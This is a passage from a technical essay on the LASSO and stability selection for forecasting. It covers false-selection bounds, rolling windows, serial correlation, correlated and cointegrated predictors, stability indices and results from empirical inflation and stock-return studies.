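The proof assumes that the LASSO does no worse than random guessing and treats all useless predictors alike. The LASSO then selects each useless predictor in a given half with probability at most q/p = 0.1. The other half is independent, so the LASSO selects the same predictor in both halves with probability at most 0.01. A predictor with a selection frequency of at least 0.9 is missing from at most 10 percent of the halves, so the LASSO must have selected it in both halves of at least 80 percent of the splits.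 For a useless predictor, this share averages at most 0.01, so it reaches 0.8 with probability at most 0.01/0.8 = 0.0125. Adding this up over 100 predictors gives at most 1.25 false selections on average.

The bound applies to the number of false selections, so its usefulness depends on how many predictors stability selection keeps. If it keeps twelve, one or two false ones are tolerable, but if it keeps two, both could be false. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would require q = 2. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) recommends a q large enough to include all the predictors that matter, which is impossible with q = 2 if more than two matter. With 1,000 candidates, q could be six for the same bound.

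Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried the method on data about vitamin production in bacteria, with 115 samples and 4,088 genes. They scrambled the values of all but six genes across samples, so the scrambled genes were noise. The cross-validated LASSO selected 14 of them. Only three of the six intact genes stood out from the noise along the ordinary LASSO path, but at least four did when genes were ranked by how often they were selected across subsamples.

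### The assumptions, and how to relax them

The bound requires independent and identically distributed observations and exchangeable useless predictors, meaning that relabelling the useless predictors would not change the joint distribution of which ones the LASSO selects. Real predictors are rarely exchangeable. In one of Meinshausen and Bühlmann's own examples, the outcome depends on two uncorrelated predictors with coefficients of one, and a third, useless predictor has the same correlation with both. If that correlation is above 0.5, the LASSO always selects the useless predictor too. At a correlation of 0.6, its covariance with the outcome is 1.2, compared with 1 for each of the real predictors, so it enters first. An economic forecaster could easily have such a predictor, for example a composite index alongside the two series it summarises. Subsampling does not help, because the LASSO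 selects the useless predictor in nearly every subsample.

Their remedy is the randomised LASSO, which gives each predictor a random penalty in every run. It selects the components instead of the composite index whenever the index gets a high penalty and the components get low ones. In the example, the randomised LASSO still selected the two real predictors almost always and the useless one much less often. They also tested the bound on two sets of real biological predictors with simulated outcomes, where exchangeability probably fails. Stability selection found nearly as many relevant predictors as the cross-validated LASSO and far fewer false ones, and the number of false ones stayed close to the target.

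Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed the exchangeability and random-guessing assumptions. They draw the halves in complementary pairs and recommend 50 pairs. Their guarantee covers predictors, useful or not, that the LASSO selects from a half-size sample with probability at most θ. On average, stability selection with threshold π keeps at most θ/(2π − 1) times as many of these predictors as a single LASSO run on half the data. With 1,000 candidates, 50 selected per run and a threshold of 0.6, setting θ to 50/1,000 gives a factor of 0.05/0.2, or a quarter.

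This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because it does not cover useless predictors with a high selection probability, such as the one in the composite index example. Shah and Samworth argue that no stronger guarantee is possible, because stability selection can only reproduce the tendencies of the method it repeats. I think they are right, so a high selection frequency is evidence that the LASSO would select the predictor again, which is not the same as evidence that the predictor matters.

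They also sharpened the bound. For each pair of halves, record whether the LASSO selected the predictor in both, and take the share of pairs in which it did. If the distribution of that share has a single peak, which they consistently saw in simulations, the bounds for 100 candidates and q = 10 become:

| Threshold | Original bound | Single-peak bound, 50 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
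| 0.75 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 1.25 | 0.43 |

A still stronger assumption about the shape lowers the bound further. In their application to 62 colon tissue samples and 1,908 genes, they allowed 0.5 expected errors and set q to 8. They selected about one gene on average with the original bound and five with the sharpest. Classification with these genes was wrong for 22 and 16 percent of the samples, respectively, compared with 33 percent for always guessing "cancer".

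### What a frequency adds to a t-statistic

When predictors are uncorrelated, the share of random half-samples in which the LASSO selects a variable contains almost no information beyond the variable's ordinary t-statistic. Estimates from these half-samples vary around the full-sample estimate with a standard deviation of about one full-sample standard error. The selection frequency is therefore about Φ(|t| − c), where t is the full-sample t-statistic and c is the LASSO's cutoff, measured in full-sample standard errors.

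Suppose that all 100 candidates are useless and the LASSO selects ten in each half-sample. The cutoff is 1.64 half-sample standard errors, or 2.33 full-sample ones. A predictor reaches a selection frequency of 0.9 only if its full-sample |t| exceeds 2.33 + 1.28 = 3.61, which happens to a useless predictor in 0.03 percent of samples. The expected number of false selections is therefore about 0.03, and the bound of 1.25 is about forty times too high. The frequency here depends only on the predictor's own |t|, which also explains why Meinshausen and Bühlmann found stability selection no better than the plain LASSO when the predictors were independent. The gains came with correlated predictors, where the LASSO's choice depends on more than one t-statistic.

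A selection frequency of 0.9 corresponds to a t-statistic of about 3.6 in this example, and is not a 90 percent probability that the predictor matters.

### Random halves of a time series

Monthly data violate the independence assumption, so random halves share much of the same noise, as they do in sample splitting. When the products of predictor and error follow a first-order autoregression, the correlation between their averages over the two halves is about 0.5 if the autoregressive coefficient is 0.5, and about 0.9 if it is 0.9.

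Then the step of the proof that multiplies 0.1 by 0.1 fails. With a correlation of 0.5, the LASSO selects a useless predictor in both halves with probability 0.025 instead of 0.01, even if λ keeps the selection probability in each half at 0.1. The same argument gives a bound of about 3.1 instead of 1.25, and about 8 with a correlation of 0.9. The forecaster can avoid most of this problem by using consecutive blocks of months as the halves. But there are few ways to cut ten years of data into two consecutive halves, so the selection frequencies can take only a few values.

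### A procedure for rolling windows

Subsampling describes the LASSO's choices within one period. To see how they change over time, a forecaster can do the following:

1. Fix the window length and the rule for λ before looking at any results. In every window, repeat the scaling of the predictors, the choice of λ and the selection.
2. For each window and predictor, record whether the LASSO selected the predictor and the sign of its coefficient. Record λ and the number of selected predictors too.
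3. Draw a chart with one row per predictor and one column per window, with one colour for positive coefficients, another for negative ones and white for dropped predictors.
4. Group near-duplicate predictors by their correlations with each other, without using the outcome, and add a row for each group that shows whether the LASSO selected at least one member.
5. Run noise predictors through the same windows and compare their frequencies with those of the real ones.

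The sign matters because a predictor selected in 60 percent of windows might have a positive coefficient in all of those windows, or a positive one in half of them and a negative one in the other half. The record of λ helps to separate changes in selection caused by the cross-validation from those caused by the predictors themselves. If λ jumps between neighbouring windows and ten predictors drop out together, the cause is probably the cross-validation.

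To estimate how often noise predictors are selected, Huang, Muller and Tarr (2025), in *Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection*, shuffle the observations and shift the outcomes by one place, so that every outcome is paired with the wrong predictors. They then run stability selection on the result and use the 95th percentile of the selection frequencies as the noise level. This preserves the correlations among the predictors, but in time series the shuffling also destroys persistence, which is a large part of the problem. If serial correlation triples the long-run variance, a cutoff that would otherwise admit a useless predictor in 10 percent of windows would admit it in 34 percent, and a shuffled benchmark would not reflect that increase.

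A better benchmark for time series is a copy of all the predictors shifted by, say, ten years, with the end wrapped around to the beginning. The copies keep their persistence and their correlations with each other, but they no longer line up with the outcome. The forecaster runs the LASSO on the real predictors and the copies together. Running it on the copies alone would be misleading with a cross-validated λ, because cross-validation tends to choose a very large λ when nothing is predictable, so the copies would rarely be selected. Using several shifts gives more noise predictors. Among 100 useless predictors, about five will be selected more often than the 95th percentile of the copies' selection frequencies, so a forecaster who singles out the most frequently selected predictor should compare its frequency with the largest frequency in each set of copies.

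### What overlapping windows do to the count

With 480 months of data and a 240-month window, there are 241 windows, but only the first and the last have no month in common. If the data are serially independent, the correlation between a useless predictor's test statistics in two windows is proportional to the number of months the windows share. For windows that start 60 months apart, it is 180/240 = 0.75.

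Suppose that the LASSO selects a useless predictor in 10 percent of windows on average. If it has selected the predictor in one window, the chance that it also does so in a later one is:

| Months between the windows | Correlation | Chance of selection in the later window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.95 | 74% |
| 60 | 0.75 | 44% |
| 120 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 240 | 0 | 10% |

A noise predictor that correlates with the target by chance can therefore stay in the model for years. On a chart, it looks the same as a predictor that mattered for a period and then stopped mattering because the economy changed.

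If the 241 windows were independent, the selection frequency of a useless predictor would average 10 percent, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Because the windows overlap, the standard deviation is 18 points, as if there were about three independent windows. Roughly one useless predictor in twenty would be selected in at least half of the windows, so with 100 candidates, a predictor selected that often is not remarkable.

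The bound for stability selection does not carry over to these frequencies, because its proof needs many pairs of disjoint halves. With 240-month windows, there is only one such pair, but the bound is loose enough that the number of useless predictors with a selection frequency above 0.9 might still stay below 1.25. With 360-month windows, there are 121 windows and no disjoint pair. The first and last windows have a correlation of 0.67, so among 100 useless predictors, the LASSO selects between three and four in both. It also selects most of those in nearly every window in between, so 1.25 is probably too low.

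Moving the window by a day instead of a month would produce many more windows without adding information. Shortening each window to 60 months would increase the number that don't overlap to eight, but the LASSO selects badly from 100 candidates with 60 observations.

### An index for the stability of the whole set

Frequencies describe one predictor at a time. To compare two penalties or two methods, a forecaster needs one number for the whole selected set. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, found at least 15 such measures in the literature. They listed five properties that a measure should have. It should work when the number of selected predictors varies, fall whenever the selections vary more, and have fixed upper and lower limits. It should reach its maximum only when all the selected sets are identical, and random selection should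 give it the same expected value however many predictors are chosen. None of the 15 had all five, so they proposed a new index:

1 − (average variance of selection) / ((q/p) × (1 − q/p)).

A predictor scores one in each run where the LASSO selects it and zero otherwise, and its variance is computed from these scores. As before, q is the average number of predictors selected.

Suppose the LASSO always selects two of ten predictors, A and either B or C, with B and C selected equally often. A and the seven predictors that are never selected have a variance of zero. B and C each have a variance of 0.25, so the average over the ten is 0.05. The denominator is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the index is 1 − 0.05/0.16 = 0.69.

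The same number follows from counting overlaps. Two runs share 1.5 predictors on average, because they always share A and share the second predictor half the time. Two pairs drawn at random from ten predictors would share 0.4 on average, and identical pairs would share 2. The observed overlap is (1.5 − 0.4)/(2 − 0.4) = 0.69 of the way from chance to perfect agreement. In *A Stability Evaluation of Feature Ranking Algorithms*, Yu describes values above 0.75 as excellent agreement and values from 0.40 to 0.75 as intermediate to good.

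If B and C are near-duplicates, the index of 0.69 understates how stable the model is, because the forecasts hardly depend on which of the two the LASSO selects. Counting them as one predictor raises the index to 1.

The index also depends heavily on how many useless predictors LASSO selects. In the earlier example with 400 observations, five strong predictors and 95 useless ones, LASSO with the λ that gives the best forecasts selects all five strong predictors in practically every sample, plus a changing group of about 15 useless ones. The index is only 0.21, compared with 0.84 at the stricter λ of 0.13. A low index therefore does not necessarily mean that the important predictors are unstable, and the forecaster has to look at the individual selection frequencies to find out.

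In *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation*, Nouraie, Smith and Muller (2025) use this dependence to choose λ, taking the smallest value at which the index exceeds 0.75. In the example, this would give a λ well above the best one for forecasting. The selected set would be more stable, but its coefficients would be shrunk more unless the forecaster refitted them.

The correction for chance is wrong for rolling windows because it assumes that the runs are separate draws. With 100 useless predictors, a 10 percent selection rate and 241 windows of 240 months, the expected index is about 0.36 instead of zero. Nogueira and colleagues' confidence intervals for the index would be far too narrow for the same reason. A forecaster can still compare the index for the real predictors with the index for shifted copies of them from the same windows.

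### Near-duplicates split the vote

When several predictors carry the same information, the LASSO tends to pick one of them in each subsample, and none reaches the threshold. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved this for a simple case. An outcome depends on an unobserved variable, such as business confidence, and slightly less on an observed one, such as an interest rate. The forecaster has two equally good surveys of business confidence with very little noise. In large samples, the LASSO selects one of the surveys first and the interest rate next. The share of subsamples in which each survey is selected therefore tends to 0.5, while the share for the interest rate tends to 1. Any threshold above 0.5 keeps the interest rate and drops both surveys, although a single survey would forecast better than the interest rate alone.

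They also simulated 200 observations of ten noisy measures of one important variable, ten weaker predictors and 80 useless ones. The noisy measures were selected less often than many of the weaker predictors. For most model sizes, least squares forecast worse with the predictors ranked highest by stability selection than with those chosen by the plain LASSO. The effect makes stability selection miss good predictors rather than admit false ones, so the bound on false selections does not detect it.

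Their remedy, cluster stability selection, records how often the LASSO selects at least one member of a group, and the error bound also holds for groups. In the example with two surveys, the group has a frequency close to 1. The method then replaces the group with an average of its members, weighted equally or in proportion to their individual frequencies. Averaging can also improve the forecasts. If each of ten measures has a correlation of 0.9 with the unobserved variable and their errors are independent, one measure leaves 19 percent of that variable's variance unexplained, but the average of all ten leaves only 2.3 percent.

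Grouping makes high frequencies easier to reach by chance. If the LASSO selects each of ten uncorrelated useless predictors 10 percent of the time, it selects at least one of them 65 percent of the time. The effect is smaller for near-duplicates because they tend to look useful by chance in the same samples, but the forecaster should still compare each group's frequency with that of a group made up of shifted copies of its members.

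Nouraie and colleagues remove the correlation instead. They rank the predictors by how well they seem to predict the outcome, then replace each with the part that the higher-ranked ones do not explain. They run stability selection on these remainders, which are uncorrelated, so selections are no longer split among correlated predictors. Nouraie and colleagues prove that this raises the stability index in Faletto and Bien's example.

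The drawback is that the order determines which of several correlated predictors is selected. They illustrate this with two predictors, one 0.8 times the other, where whichever comes first stays in the model. If the ranking puts every relevant predictor ahead of the useless ones correlated with it, the LASSO can recover the right set. With rolling windows, however, the forecaster would have to repeat the ranking in each window, and two near-duplicate surveys might change places from one window to the next, which would make the selection unstable again.

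Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, keep the original predictors and use a similar ranking to set the penalties. The top-ranked predictor gets no penalty, the second gets half the usual penalty, the third gets two thirds, and so on. Near-duplicate predictors then get different penalties, which makes the choice between them more stable. Nouraie et al. acknowledge that the accuracy of the selection still depends on the ranking.

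### Frequencies are biased estimates of selection probabilities

Shah and Samworth point out that the share of half-size subsamples in which the LASSO selects a predictor is an unbiased estimate of its selection probability with half the observations, but generally a biased one for the full sample. A frequency of 80 percent therefore does not generally mean that the LASSO would select the predictor in 80 percent of new samples of the full size. With 400 observations and λ = 0.13, the LASSO selects a useless predictor in 0.9 percent of samples and a predictor with a coefficient of 0.2 in 92 percent. With 200 observations and the same λ, it selects them in 6.6 and 84 percent, so subsampling 400 observations overstates the selection probability of the useless predictor and understates that of the useful one. Shah and Samworth accept this bias because averaging over many halves makes the estimate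 much less variable than a single yes or no from the full sample.

Bootstrap samples have as many observations as the original, but their selection frequencies are still biased, because the bootstrap treats the estimates from one sample as the true values. At a cutoff of 1.4 standard errors, the LASSO selects a useless predictor in 16 percent of samples. If the predictor's estimate is 2.4 standard errors from zero in the forecaster's sample, the LASSO selects it in 84 percent of bootstrap samples. Averaged over all original samples, the LASSO selects a useless predictor in 32 percent of bootstrap samples, twice the correct value.

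Schemet and colleagues saw such a bias in their simulated survival data. Averaged over 32 simulation settings, the original LASSO selected 3.7 relevant predictors and 5.9 irrelevant ones. In bootstrap samples with the same λ, it selected 3.7 relevant and 8.2 irrelevant predictors, and choosing λ again by cross-validation raised the number of irrelevant ones to 9.9. Much of the increase probably occurs because their bootstrap generated data from the refitted model, in which every irrelevant predictor that the LASSO had selected has a non-zero coefficient. For relevant predictors, the extra shrinkage that Harris and Breheny found when resampling whole observations should lower the selection frequencies.

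Schemet and colleagues also repeated the selection on data from 144 breast cancer patients, with 70 genes measured. The LASSO selected four genes on the original data, but it selected exactly the same four in only 0.6 percent of 500 bootstrap samples. Of those four, it selected PRC1 in 78.4 percent of the samples and QSCN6L1 in 48.6 percent. Some of the changes seemed to be near-duplicate genes replacing each other. For example, one of the four had a correlation of 0.98 with a gene that the LASSO had originally left out.

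Matching the exact set is a strict standard, so the figure of 0.6 percent is less alarming than it sounds. In the example with five strong and 95 useless predictors, the LASSO would almost never select exactly the five strong ones at the best λ for forecasting, because it would have to exclude all 95 useless ones at once. The selection frequencies of the individual genes are more informative, even though they are biased upward.

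The instability matters because it affects inference about the coefficients. In the simulations of Schemet and colleagues, nominal 90 percent intervals had an average coverage of 68 percent with textbook standard errors, 72 percent with a bootstrap that kept the selected set fixed, and 87 to 89 percent with a bootstrap that repeated the selection. Repeating the selection made the bootstrap intervals 15 to 32 percent longer. In the cancer data, the textbook intervals for two of the four genes excluded zero, but the intervals from the bootstrap that repeated the selection included it. PRC1's interval excluded zero with both methods. Selection frequencies alone would not have shown this, because they don't measure the size of a coefficient.

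### Choosing the threshold

Meinshausen and Bühlmann wrote that thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 tend to give very similar results. Huang and colleagues disagree. They give an example where the threshold that best separates relevant from useless predictors lies outside that range, and show that with weak signals or small samples, relevant predictors can have such low frequencies that a fixed threshold misses them. Both claims can be true, as the example with uncorrelated predictors shows. There, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the required t-statistic from 2.58 to 3.61:

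| True coefficient, in standard errors | Kept at threshold 0.6 | Kept at threshold 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 99.97% | 99% |
| 3 | 66% | 27% |
| 0 | 1% | 0.03% |

The threshold hardly matters for strong predictors, but it largely determines whether predictors with coefficients about three standard errors from zero are kept. Such predictors are common in macroeconomic data.

Huang and colleagues choose the threshold from the data. They discard every predictor whose selection frequency is below the noise level from the shuffled data, then sort the remaining frequencies from highest to lowest. They treat the frequencies on either side of a possible threshold as draws from two normal distributions and choose the split that fits best. This works well if there is a gap between the relevant and the useless predictors. If many predictors matter a little, the frequencies decline smoothly, and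 the method still returns a threshold because it always splits the list.

For rolling windows, comparing how often LASSO selects a predictor with how often it selects time-shifted copies of that predictor gives a more defensible cutoff than any fixed number. Selection in 40 percent of windows might be well above the noise level for a series with little persistence, while 70 percent might be unremarkable for an interest rate that drifts for years. A single threshold for all predictors would therefore be too lenient on the interest rate. With 480 months of data, however, few of the shifts are far enough apart to count as separate evidence.

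## Why the selected variables change from one window to the next

If the LASSO selects survey A in one window and survey B in the next, the change may be due to noise, the two surveys may carry the same information, or the economy may have changed. A selection frequency cannot distinguish these explanations, because each can give a predictor a frequency of 50 percent. The explanations differ in when the selection changes, which predictors move together, and what happens to the forecasts.

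### Flickering at the edge of the penalty

With uncorrelated predictors, the LASSO selects a predictor when its least-squares estimate is more than λ from zero. Moving a 120-month window forward by one month replaces one observation, which typically changes the estimate by about 0.13 standard errors. An estimate close to λ can therefore cross it several times in a few years. The table gives the expected number of entries and exits over 120 moves of the window, for independent data with constant coefficients and a constant λ.

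| Distance between the true coefficient and λ, in standard errors | Expected entries and exits in ten years |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.05 |

Ten predictors within one standard error of the cutoff would produce between 30 and 50 changes in ten years of a completely stable economy.

Changes in the selected variables hardly affect the LASSO forecast, because a predictor enters with a coefficient close to zero. They affect the forecast more after refitting by least squares. With λ = 0.13, the refitted coefficient jumps from 0 to about 0.13 in the month the predictor enters, and the forecast jumps by about 0.13 times the predictor's current value.

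Choosing λ again in every window adds a second source of noise. In the earlier example with 400 observations, if the λ chosen by cross-validation rises from 0.07 to 0.13, about 14 useless predictors drop out together. They are the ones with the smallest coefficients, and most of the predictors selected at the larger λ were also selected at the smaller one. A forecaster can check for this by rerunning every window with the same λ.

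### Ten random parts of one housing survey

Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, predicted the logarithm of home value for 51,808 owner-occupied homes from 150 characteristics and 12 indicators for missing answers. All the data came from the 2011 American Housing Survey, so the economy could not have changed between samples. They trained the models on 10,000 homes and tested them on the other 41,808. The LASSO explained 43.3 percent of the variance in the test homes, compared with 41.7 percent for least squares on all the variables.

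To study the selected variables, they chose λ once, using a random tenth of the homes and taking the value that best predicted the rest. They then divided all the homes into ten random parts of about 5,180 each and ran the LASSO on every part with that λ. Keeping λ fixed separates instability in the fitted model from instability in cross-validation, though they report similar results when they choose λ again in each part.

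Few variables followed a stable pattern across the ten parts, and the LASSO often used a variable in one part and dropped it in another. The share of variance explained still stayed roughly the same. Mullainathan and Spiess attribute this to correlated variables that can substitute for each other. For example, the LASSO can build similar predictions from a home's number of rooms or its floor area, and which one it picks depends on the sample.

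Changes over time cannot explain why the selected variables differ across the ten parts, since all the data come from one survey year. Re-tuning cannot explain it either. The differences could come from swapping substitutes or from useless variables entering by chance, and the design cannot distinguish between these because both leave the fit unchanged. A λ chosen for prediction admits many useless variables, so chance probably explains some of the variation.

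Selection counts from the ten parts are much more informative than counts from rolling windows because the parts have no homes in common. If the LASSO selects a useless variable in 10 percent of samples, the chance that it selects the variable in at least five of the ten parts is 0.16 percent. For the overlapping 240-month windows in the previous section, the chance of selection in at least half the windows was about 5 percent.

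### Substitutes that swap

Suppose growth depends on survey B with a coefficient of 0.5, survey A has a correlation of 0.98 with B, and the noise variance is one. With 120 months of data, A has the higher sample correlation with growth in about three windows out of ten, so the LASSO selects A first. With 480 months, this still happens in about one window in seven. Forecasting from A instead of B adds only 0.5² × (1 − 0.98²) ≈ 0.01 to the expected squared error.

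On the chart, one predictor drops out at about the time another enters with the same sign and a similar coefficient, and the forecasts barely change. If the forecaster has grouped the near-duplicate predictors into one row, that row has no gap.

In 2008, De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin found indirect evidence that series can substitute for one another in forecasts from a large macroeconomic panel. Forecasts from LASSO regression were highly correlated with forecasts from principal components, which are weighted averages of all the series, and were about as accurate. A few selected series can evidently capture the movements that the whole panel shares. If so, many different selections of a few series would forecast nearly as well.

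### A break in the economy

The selected set responds slowly to a lasting change in a coefficient. Suppose a predictor's coefficient falls from 0.5 to zero in a single month, the forecaster uses a 120-month window, and λ is 0.2. The least-squares estimate is roughly the average coefficient over the window, so it declines by about 0.004 a month and reaches 0.2 after 72 months. The LASSO therefore keeps the predictor for about six years after its coefficient has fallen to zero. A predictor whose coefficient rises from zero to 0.5 enters after about 48 months.

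Forecast accuracy falls as soon as the break occurs. Before the break, the LASSO's coefficient of 0.3 lowers the expected loss by 0.5² − 0.2² = 0.21, compared with leaving the predictor out. In the month after the break, the same coefficient raises the expected loss by 0.3² = 0.09. The selected set changes only years later, and the new set then persists, so a date taken from the selection chart will be too late.

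The selected set can also change when the coefficients stay constant and only the correlations between predictors shift. In the earlier example with two interest rates, the LASSO dropped the short rate when their correlation was 0.9. If the correlation falls to 0.5, the LASSO keeps both at the same λ, with coefficients of 0.36 and −0.26. The full-model coefficients are the same in both periods, so it would be wrong to conclude that the short rate had begun to matter.

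### Persistent predictors that look relevant by chance

Two unrelated series that both drift slowly will often appear correlated in a short sample. Tonini, Chiaromonte and Giovannelli (2024), in *ARMAr-LASSO*, trace the effect on the LASSO. If two independent series each carry over a share φ of their previous value, the variance of their sample correlation is larger than with independent data by a factor of about

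(1 + φ²)/(1 − φ²).

For φ = 0.9 the factor is 9.5, so 120 months give about as much information about the correlation as 13 independent observations. The standard deviation of the sample correlation is then 0.28, compared with 0.09 for 120 independent observations.

One simulation used ten independent series with persistence φ between 0 and 0.95 and samples of 50, 100 and 250, with 5,000 datasets for each combination. The largest sample correlation among the ten rose with φ and fell with the sample size. Fifty observations with φ = 0.3 gave results similar to 250 observations with φ = 0.9. Persistence raises the sample correlation between two series only when it has the same sign in both. If one series tends to alternate from month to month while the other drifts, their sample correlation is closer to zero than with serially independent data.

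Such correlations can make the LASSO select useless predictors even when the outcome contains no noise. Suppose five predictors matter equally and positively, and treat them as uncorrelated with each other in the sample. The LASSO shrinks all five coefficients, which leaves part of each predictor's effect in the residual. It then also selects a useless predictor if the sum of that predictor's sample correlations with the five exceeds one in absolute value. Over 120 months, this practically never happens with independent data, but it happens for about 11 percent of useless predictors when φ = 0.9.

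Forecasts several months ahead have serially correlated errors, which make the selection less stable. Pesaran and Smith (2024), in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, stress that this correlation matters when selecting predictors for such horizons. Suppose the target is inflation over the next twelve months, so that consecutive errors share eleven of their twelve monthly shocks. At a λ of 1.4 ordinary standard errors, the LASSO selects a useless predictor with φ = 0.9 about 63 percent of the time in large samples, compared with 16 percent for a useless predictor with no persistence.

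On the chart, a spuriously selected predictor can look like one whose effect has ended, but the sign of its coefficient in one window does little to predict the sign in a later, non-overlapping window. Spurious selection is also concentrated among slow-moving series and becomes more common at longer horizons.

Tonini and colleagues remove the persistence before selecting. They fit an ARMA model, which predicts a series from its own past values and past shocks, to every predictor and give the LASSO the residuals. They also add lags of the outcome. If a predictor and the error both have φ = 0.9, subtracting 0.9 times last month's equation from this month's gives

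y(t) = 0.9 × y(t−1) + β × (news in the predictor) + (new shock),

so the coefficient β is unchanged and the lagged outcome replaces the predictor's past. If the predictor and the error differ in persistence, this holds only approximately. In their simulations and in forecasts of euro-area consumer prices, their method kept fewer variables and forecast better than LASSO-based alternatives.

### Predictors that wander together

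Cointegrated predictors, such as dividends and stock prices, cause a different error. *On LASSO for Predictive Regression* notes that the dividend–price ratio is essentially the gap between the two. A forecaster who lists dividends and prices as separate candidates relies on the LASSO to find that combination.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) show in *Cointegrated Regressors* that the LASSO may fail to use the gap between two cointegrated series, even when the gap predicts the outcome, with any amount of data. Suppose that the gap has variance one, that the outcome depends on it with a coefficient of 0.2, and that each series has monthly shocks with variance one. To use the gap, the LASSO must give one series the coefficient b and the other −b. Over 400 months, a random walk with such shocks has a standard deviation of about 8.2, and the penalty applies to coefficients on the standardised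 scale. With λ = 0.07, the penalty therefore rises by 2 × 8.2 × 0.07 ≈ 1.1 per unit of b, while the fit improves by at most 0.2 per unit, so the LASSO leaves the gap out. With 1,600 months, λ halves but the standard deviations double, so the penalty rises at the same rate. If the forecaster entered the gap as a predictor of its own, the penalty would rise by only 0.07 per unit.

With these numbers, the two series have a correlation above 0.99 in a 400-month window, but the signal lies entirely in the difference between them. A forecaster who groups them as near-duplicates will not notice the mistake. Series whose difference matters therefore need to be treated separately from interchangeable ones. The simplest precaution is to include known gaps between series, such as interest-rate spreads and valuation ratios, among the candidates.

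Chen and colleagues replace the LASSO penalty with SCAD or a similar one. With the usual settings, the SCAD penalty on a coefficient is at most 2.35λ², however large the coefficient is. Including the gap therefore improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty if the gap's coefficient exceeds about 3.1λ. This threshold is 0.21 with 400 months of data and 0.11 with 1,600, and it keeps falling as the sample grows. In their simulations and in forecasts of euro-area unemployment, these penalties selected variables better and forecast more accurately than the LASSO. Their theory assumes that the non-zero coefficients are not too small, so Leeb and Pötscher's objections to the oracle property still apply.

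*On LASSO for Predictive Regression* proves that, for a fixed number of predictors, the adaptive LASSO breaks up a useless cointegrated group in large samples but may keep some of its members. The preliminary least-squares estimates of these members' coefficients converge more slowly than those for ordinary random walks, so their penalties are too small. Running the adaptive LASSO again on the selected variables removes these members, because a series without its partner behaves like an ordinary random walk. With rolling windows, the member of a useless group that is kept could well differ from one window to the next. In an application with 12 predictors of S&P 500 returns, the one-round and two-round versions both forecast well across several window lengths and horizons.

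### What forecasting studies have recorded

Studies of stock returns come closest to showing that the selected variables change because the underlying relationships change. Pesaran and Timmermann (1995) reselected a regression for monthly US stock returns each month, using only the data available at the time. They searched over combinations of a short list of economic variables instead of using the LASSO. The variables' predictive power tended to vary with the volatility of returns. It was low in the calm markets of the 1960s, but in the volatile 1970s investors could have profited from it after transaction costs. The improvement in forecasts makes it unlikely that noise alone explains the whole pattern.

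Chinco, Clark-Joseph and Ye (2019) used the LASSO to forecast a stock's return over the next minute from the recent returns of all the other stocks, re-estimating on half-hour windows. The selected predictors were few, short-lived and hard to guess in advance, and using them improved the out-of-sample fit. They also tended to be stocks with news about their business. This last finding is the most useful for identifying why the selection changes, because sampling noise should not favor firms with news. Macroeconomic forecasters rarely have such an outside check or nearly as many separate windows.

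Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, forecast US inflation up to twelve months ahead using 124 monthly series from 1960 to 2015, with four lags of each. The table shows root mean squared errors divided by that of a random-walk forecast, so the random walk scores 1.

| Method | One month ahead, 1990–2000 | One month ahead, 2001–2015 | Twelve months ahead, 1990–2000 | Twelve months ahead, 2001–2015 |
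| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoregression | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| LASSO | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive LASSO | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

In the journal version, Medeiros and colleagues (2021) conclude that models with many predictors are systematically more accurate than the benchmarks and that the random forest is the best of these models.

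They summarised the LASSO's selections by group (prices, employment, money, interest and exchange rates and so on) and by forecast horizon, over the whole period from 1990 to 2015. Grouping means that selections divided between two price indices are counted together. But pooling all 26 years hides when each group was selected, so a group that the LASSO used only in the 1990s could have the same share as one that it used on and off throughout. The summary shows which groups the predictors come from but contains no evidence on why they change.

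*Real-time inflation forecasting with high-dimensional models* (Garcia, Medeiros and Vasconcelos, 2017) forecasts Brazilian inflation from 59 macroeconomic variables and 34 variables based on a survey of professional forecasters. It uses nine-year rolling windows to make 48 monthly forecasts for 2012 to 2015. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points of monthly inflation.

| Method | Five days ahead | One month and five days | Five months and five days | Eleven months and five days |
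| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LASSO | 0.095 | 0.185 | 0.283 | 0.333 |
| Adaptive LASSO | 0.098 | 0.158 | 0.242 | 0.246 |
| Average of small regressions | 0.105 | 0.164 | 0.229 | 0.226 |
| Survey median | 0.095 | 0.183 | 0.257 | 0.260 |
| Autoregression | 0.230 | 0.289 | 0.318 | 0.264 |

The LASSO and the adaptive LASSO kept very few variables at the two shortest horizons, where the adaptive version was mostly a combination of the professionals' forecasts. Both kept more at longer horizons, especially the LASSO, whose forecasts eventually became less accurate than the autoregression. Garcia and colleagues explain that the professionals' forecasts are very precise a few days before publication but lose their power further ahead, when many variables each become a little relevant. The longer lists may also arise because the errors at long horizons are serially correlated, and a LASSO that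 treats them as independent will admit more useless predictors. Either explanation would account for a longer list with worse forecasts.

Swaps between selected variables are almost certain because the list of candidates includes several versions of the same survey forecast. For the coming inflation figure, it contains the median of all the professionals, the square of that median, the mean, and the median of the five most accurate professionals. A low selection frequency for any one of these would therefore not be evidence against the survey. The 48 windows also overlap heavily, and even the first and last share 61 of their 108 months.

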